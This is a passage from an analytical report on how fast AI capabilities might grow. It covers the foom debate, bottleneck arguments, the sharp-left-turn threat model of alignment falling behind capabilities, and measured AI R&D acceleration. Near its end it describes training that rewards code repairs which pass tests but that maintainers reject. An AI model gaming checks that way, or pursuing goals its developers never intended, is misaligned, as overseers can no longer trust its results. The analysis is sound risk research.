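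If only half of each gain carries over to harder problems, the agent needs six rounds instead of three, and if none carries over, it makes no progress on them.

This loop needs no new data from the world when a computer can check the answers, as in board games, formal proofs and programs with complete tests. The rules determine which answers are right, so the agent needs only computation to find them. In medicine or robotics, the agent has to wait for real-world results. AI research falls in between, because a computer can score a new training method automatically, but only after a training run that may take weeks on expensive chips. Much of the argument about fast gains is about AI research, because an AI that improves it would speed up the development of its own successors.

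### When the product does the research

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a system that could start a loop of self-improvement. In his 2017 MIRI reply to Chollet, he preferred the more general question of how ability grows with resources and further optimization, and noted that AlphaGo Zero had improved very fast without redesigning itself.

A simple model shows what the loop depends on. Suppose AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its own quality, and each doubling of the total research done so far doubles that quality r times. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the later ones take

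| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 512 years |
| 0.9 | 13 months | 2 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.1 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days |

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that self-improvement should either peter out or explode, since steady growth would need just the right rate of diminishing returns. The top and bottom rows fit his prediction. But for any r from 0.9 to 1.1, the pace changes by at most a factor of two over ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement. So a long stretch of fairly steady growth doesn't require a remarkable coincidence.

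### Algorithms or accumulated content?

Yudkowsky made that argument in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. The exchange later became a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI going from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or less.

Yudkowsky expected better cognitive algorithms to matter most. The human brain is a fairly modest revision of an ape's, yet it let people create things in a few thousand years that evolution had not produced in hundreds of millions. People can't rewrite the algorithms their brains run, and an AI that could rewrite its own might pull ahead of everyone else.

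Hanson thought most ability comes from content, a huge stock of specific knowledge and tools that no single insight can replace. Many teams build up content and trade it, so he expected growth to spread through the economy instead of concentrating in one project. One of his test cases was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. Its inventions included the mouse, but the whole industry benefited, and Engelbart's team never gained a large lead over the others.

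What Hanson calls content is close to what this report calls a prior. Language models support his view in that they needed an enormous amount of human text. But they also count against it, because he had doubted that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data to the right mathematical design, and training a transformer on text is close to that.

AlphaGo Zero is Yudkowsky's best example of an algorithm producing its own content. In three days of playing against itself, the program surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many centuries. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning to reason well, so he asked why a similar system couldn't surpass people at scientific investigation too. One answer is that Go has a perfect checker and most scientific questions don't. This answer applies to fewer fields than it did in 2017, since mathematics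 and much of programming have turned out to have such checkers too.

### Bottlenecks

In his 2017 essay, Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem but also argued that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and that if one part of a system improves itself, the other parts will hold it back. He observed that many things already improve themselves in a sense without any explosion, as when robots build better robots or investors reinvest their profits.

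Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. He also proposed a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but can't run any new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because the researchers would have to wait for their computers. A standard formula connects the two numbers:

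speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work that stays slow + remaining share ÷ speed of the rest)

A 50-fold speed-up means that only about 2 percent of the work stays slow. If 20 percent stays slow, the speed-up can't exceed 5-fold, however fast the researchers think, and at 50 percent it can't exceed 2-fold. Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree about this share, and neither offered a measurement.

The philosopher David Thorstad gives a more careful version of the skeptical case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest component limits a growing system, and that exponential growth in hardware has often brought only linear gains in performance. For the first point, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

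In the model above, that figure is evidence for fast progress. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period. So r was about 5, and chips that designed their own successors at a speed proportional to their density would have improved explosively. Real chips didn't, because people designed them and factories took years to build. Thorstad's other two points seem stronger to me. Slow components can hold back even a process with excellent returns, and with a fixed prior, a thousand times the hardware adds only 10 bits.

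### A simple core that nobody has found

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends something close to Yudkowsky's old scenario, though without the self-improvement. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and researchers have yet to discover. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one uniform learning algorithm. The genome has room for only a compact design, and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to it. In his view, developers of language models make up for the missing core with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

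He expects a human-level AI of the new kind to need a thousandth of the training computation that language models used in 2022, and about one gaming graphics card to be enough both to train it and to run it at human speed. Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects it to reach superintelligence after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which extrapolates from language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

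Byrnes contrasts three expectations about how AI will come to do a new kind of work, such as industrial design. Economists expect people to adapt AI to the work, and many AI researchers expect other AIs to adapt it. Byrnes expects the AI to learn the job without anyone adapting it, as a person learns to use a new remote-controlled robot within hours. On his view, b would be tiny in the toy model that treats training as a budget of bits.

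The cortex is good evidence that a compact, general learning procedure exists. It's much weaker evidence that finding one would cause a leap in capability within weeks, because a human brain needs about 20 years of experience, plus everything earlier generations wrote down, to become an engineer. A learner a thousand times faster than a brain could get through 20 years' worth of text and simulation in about a week, but it couldn't make a factory or a patient respond a thousand times faster.

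Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the core, given the money at stake. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields, but points out that people were slow to put wheels on suitcases, and that many mathematical proofs look simple only after someone has found them. He also predicts that language models will help find the new method only in the way earlier research tools did. OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics results weaken that prediction. If a model can invent a completely new construction for a proof, as Moshkovitz thinks one did, models might also find a better learning algorithm, and sooner than people would. Byrnes says he may not care who finds it, because he is worried about what happens afterwards.

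### Could search switch on late?

Wentworth's account of general-purpose search suggests that capabilities could jump without a new kind of AI. Training might fill a network with heuristics for many fields and only later produce a search process that can use them all. Suppose the heuristics in each of 50 fields leave the network 10 bits short of a solution, so that it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If it then learns to generate and test a thousand candidates, its success rate rises to about 63 percent in all 50 fields. Earlier test scores would have shown little of the years of slow learning that made the jump possible.

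The closest thing to a fast capability gain so far is the arrival of reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Both had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference. OpenAI released other reasoning models between the two, so the improvement was spread over months.

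Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. It describes a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. That would fit the view that the new skill is partly a prior for particular kinds of work, although a limit of five attempts also leaves less room for search.

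### The sharp left turn

In the most worrying version of a sudden jump, alignment fails to keep up with capabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI named this the sharp left turn in 2022. He reasoned that the world corrects an agent's mistaken beliefs, since an agent with false ideas about physics will fail at engineering, but doesn't correct a goal that its developers never intended. His main precedent was human evolution. Human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards, and people now use contraception even though evolution selected their ancestors for having descendants.

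Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and the genes it passes on change very slowly over generations. Pope estimates that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes only one in that time. If culture passes on even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times as fast as it would through evolution. On this account, human abilities took off without a sudden change in the brain, because culture began to preserve what brains were already learning.

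AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the result, so they don't waste learning on this scale. To waste as much as evolution did, an AI lab would have to give an inner learning process billions of times more optimization than the outer one and then delete what the inner process had learned. Pope adds that contraception is a poor analogy for an AI that goes wrong after deployment, because a modern human brain learns from scratch in the modern world.

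Pope's explanation of the human case is probably incomplete. Other animals, including chimpanzees and whales, also learn from one another but never had a similar leap in capabilities, so something about human brains or language must have mattered too. A commenter asked why there was another leap with agriculture, long after people had culture. Even so, Soares needs a reason to expect the same pattern in AI, and evolution alone doesn't provide one.

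Today's models resemble Pope's animals in that they lose most of what they work out in a session when it ends. Millions of agents may each discover the same trick and lose it. If developers found a reliable way to pool such discoveries, progress could speed up for the reason Pope gives. The speedup would be far smaller than the one humans had, because developers already keep the results of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

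Pope thought fast progress could come from AI that contributes to AI research or AI that seeks out its own training data. He expected both to be less abrupt than the human takeoff, and alignment methods mostly to keep working through them. He thought that even then, an AI would have trouble becoming competent in a new domain without gathering data from it.

### Smooth curves that became steeper

Millidge expects AI systems that rely mostly on amortized optimization to improve along a power law, with few sudden jumps. Suppose the part of a model's loss that training can remove is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Increasing computation tenfold then removes 11 percent of that part, and another tenfold increase removes 11 percent of what is left. A developer who multiplies computation by the same factor every year would see smooth progress that gradually slows.

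METR's time horizons have grown smoothly too, but their growth has not slowed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but they brought no very large jumps. He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or a tenfold increase each year.

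*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already noted the tenfold pace and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November. The trend also depends fairly little on the method of analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed human attempts and uncertain human times, and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

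Pretraining loss shows a much sharper bend. Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models on code that OpenAI had kept out of training in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

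This doesn't refute the power law, which relates loss to resources but doesn't predict how fast resources will grow or how much better researchers will use them. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the steep fall in loss to a delay. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power took effect within a few months. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Part of the steep fall may therefore be catching up, in which case the pace won't last. Mowshowitz also reports a suspicion that the bend is a measurement artifact. He doubts it, although the test set is small.

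Broader capability scores for OpenAI's models didn't bend in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers propose, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A new model might have a much better prior but gain less than its predecessor from long reasoning, so its score after such reasoning would rise less than expected from its loss.

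### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out whether its models were improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

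METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If that guess is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and other causes for 0.18. AI would be adding about 60 percent as much progress as Anthropic would make without it. Pope expected a sharp upward bend at around the point where AI contributes more than people do. On these numbers, Anthropic was approaching that point but hadn't reached it.

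Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster in late 2025 because Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI, rather than because of AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had produced a second speed-up, the industry's best models should now be improving four times as fast as they were before 2024, and they aren't. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

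Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

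The different measures of acceleration don't agree on its size.

| Measure | Recent rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 times |
| METR's time horizon (doublings per year, 3.6 against 7 months) | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's capability index, its own models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's capability index, all developers | 1.4 times |
| Epoch AI's index from WeirdML | No acceleration |

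Claims of fast capability gains cover different periods and use different scales. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. Whether a model is a "big leap" therefore depends partly on the measure, so anyone who claims that progress is fast needs to specify what is growing fast. For example, an increase in the time horizon from 1 hour to 10 adds 9 hours, and an increase from 10 to 100 adds 90, but both are the same distance on METR's logarithmic chart.

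### A better prior can be a fast gain

The weak form of the fitted-prior view leaves open how long an agent takes to get a prior that fits. Pachocki comes close to the fitted-prior view when he writes that most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He also expects that AI could help bring about a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

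OpenAI's loss figures show how much a better prior could help. If they are in the usual units, natural logarithms per token, a fall of 0.156 makes a 1,000-token piece of unseen code 225 bits more probable, compared with 32 bits at the earlier yearly rate. Most of those bits concern exact wording, such as variable names, that could differ without changing what the code does. But if a tenth of them affect whether the code works, one year of pretraining progress would replace several million tries, and adding that much search to an unchanged prior would take several million times the computation.

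Even the strong form is compatible with rapid change. Suppose AI stays incompetent in every field until someone trains it there, but automated researchers can collect the data, write the tests and finish the training in a month. A company could then enter a new field every month, or many fields at once if it had enough chips. An employer would hardly notice the difference between this and a general problem solver, except in emergencies, when nobody has a month to prepare, and in fields where the data doesn't exist.

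### What stays slow

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats this as one of the report's two central conclusions, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

The measured speed-up is also too small to settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Chollet. By the formula above, a lab that did half its work instantly and the other half at the old speed would be twice as fast. A speed-up of 1.9 times is therefore consistent with a slow share of 50 percent, which would leave almost no room for further acceleration, but also with a slow share of 2 percent, which would leave far more. If progress reached five times the old rate, the slow share could be no more than 20 percent.

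Forecasts made in 2026 differ accordingly. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which makes nearly full automation of AI research plausible by the end of 2027. METR's *Notes* lists a simple model by Thomas Kwa, published in February, that predicts 99 percent automation around 2032. Kwa later cited an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day to argue that coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' output. But the pace of research doesn't rise by the same factor if experiments still have to wait for chips.

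Physical experiments are slow on almost every view. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials on patients. An AI that did everything else in an afternoon would shorten this to six years, which is about 1.7 times as fast. Yudkowsky would reply that a smarter designer needs fewer trials, and he warned against assuming that learning from the world must take decades just because it takes some experience. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could learn to control a new robot body in hours. Both could be right about learning, but cells would still grow and diseases would still progress at their usual speed.

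When the checker is unreliable, the loop between search and prior can quickly reinforce bad solutions. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written repairs that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Suppose a model's attempts include equal numbers of good repairs and unacceptable ones that pass. Training on the test results rewards both equally, so it could raise the share of repairs that pass to nearly 100 percent while maintainers still rejected half of them.
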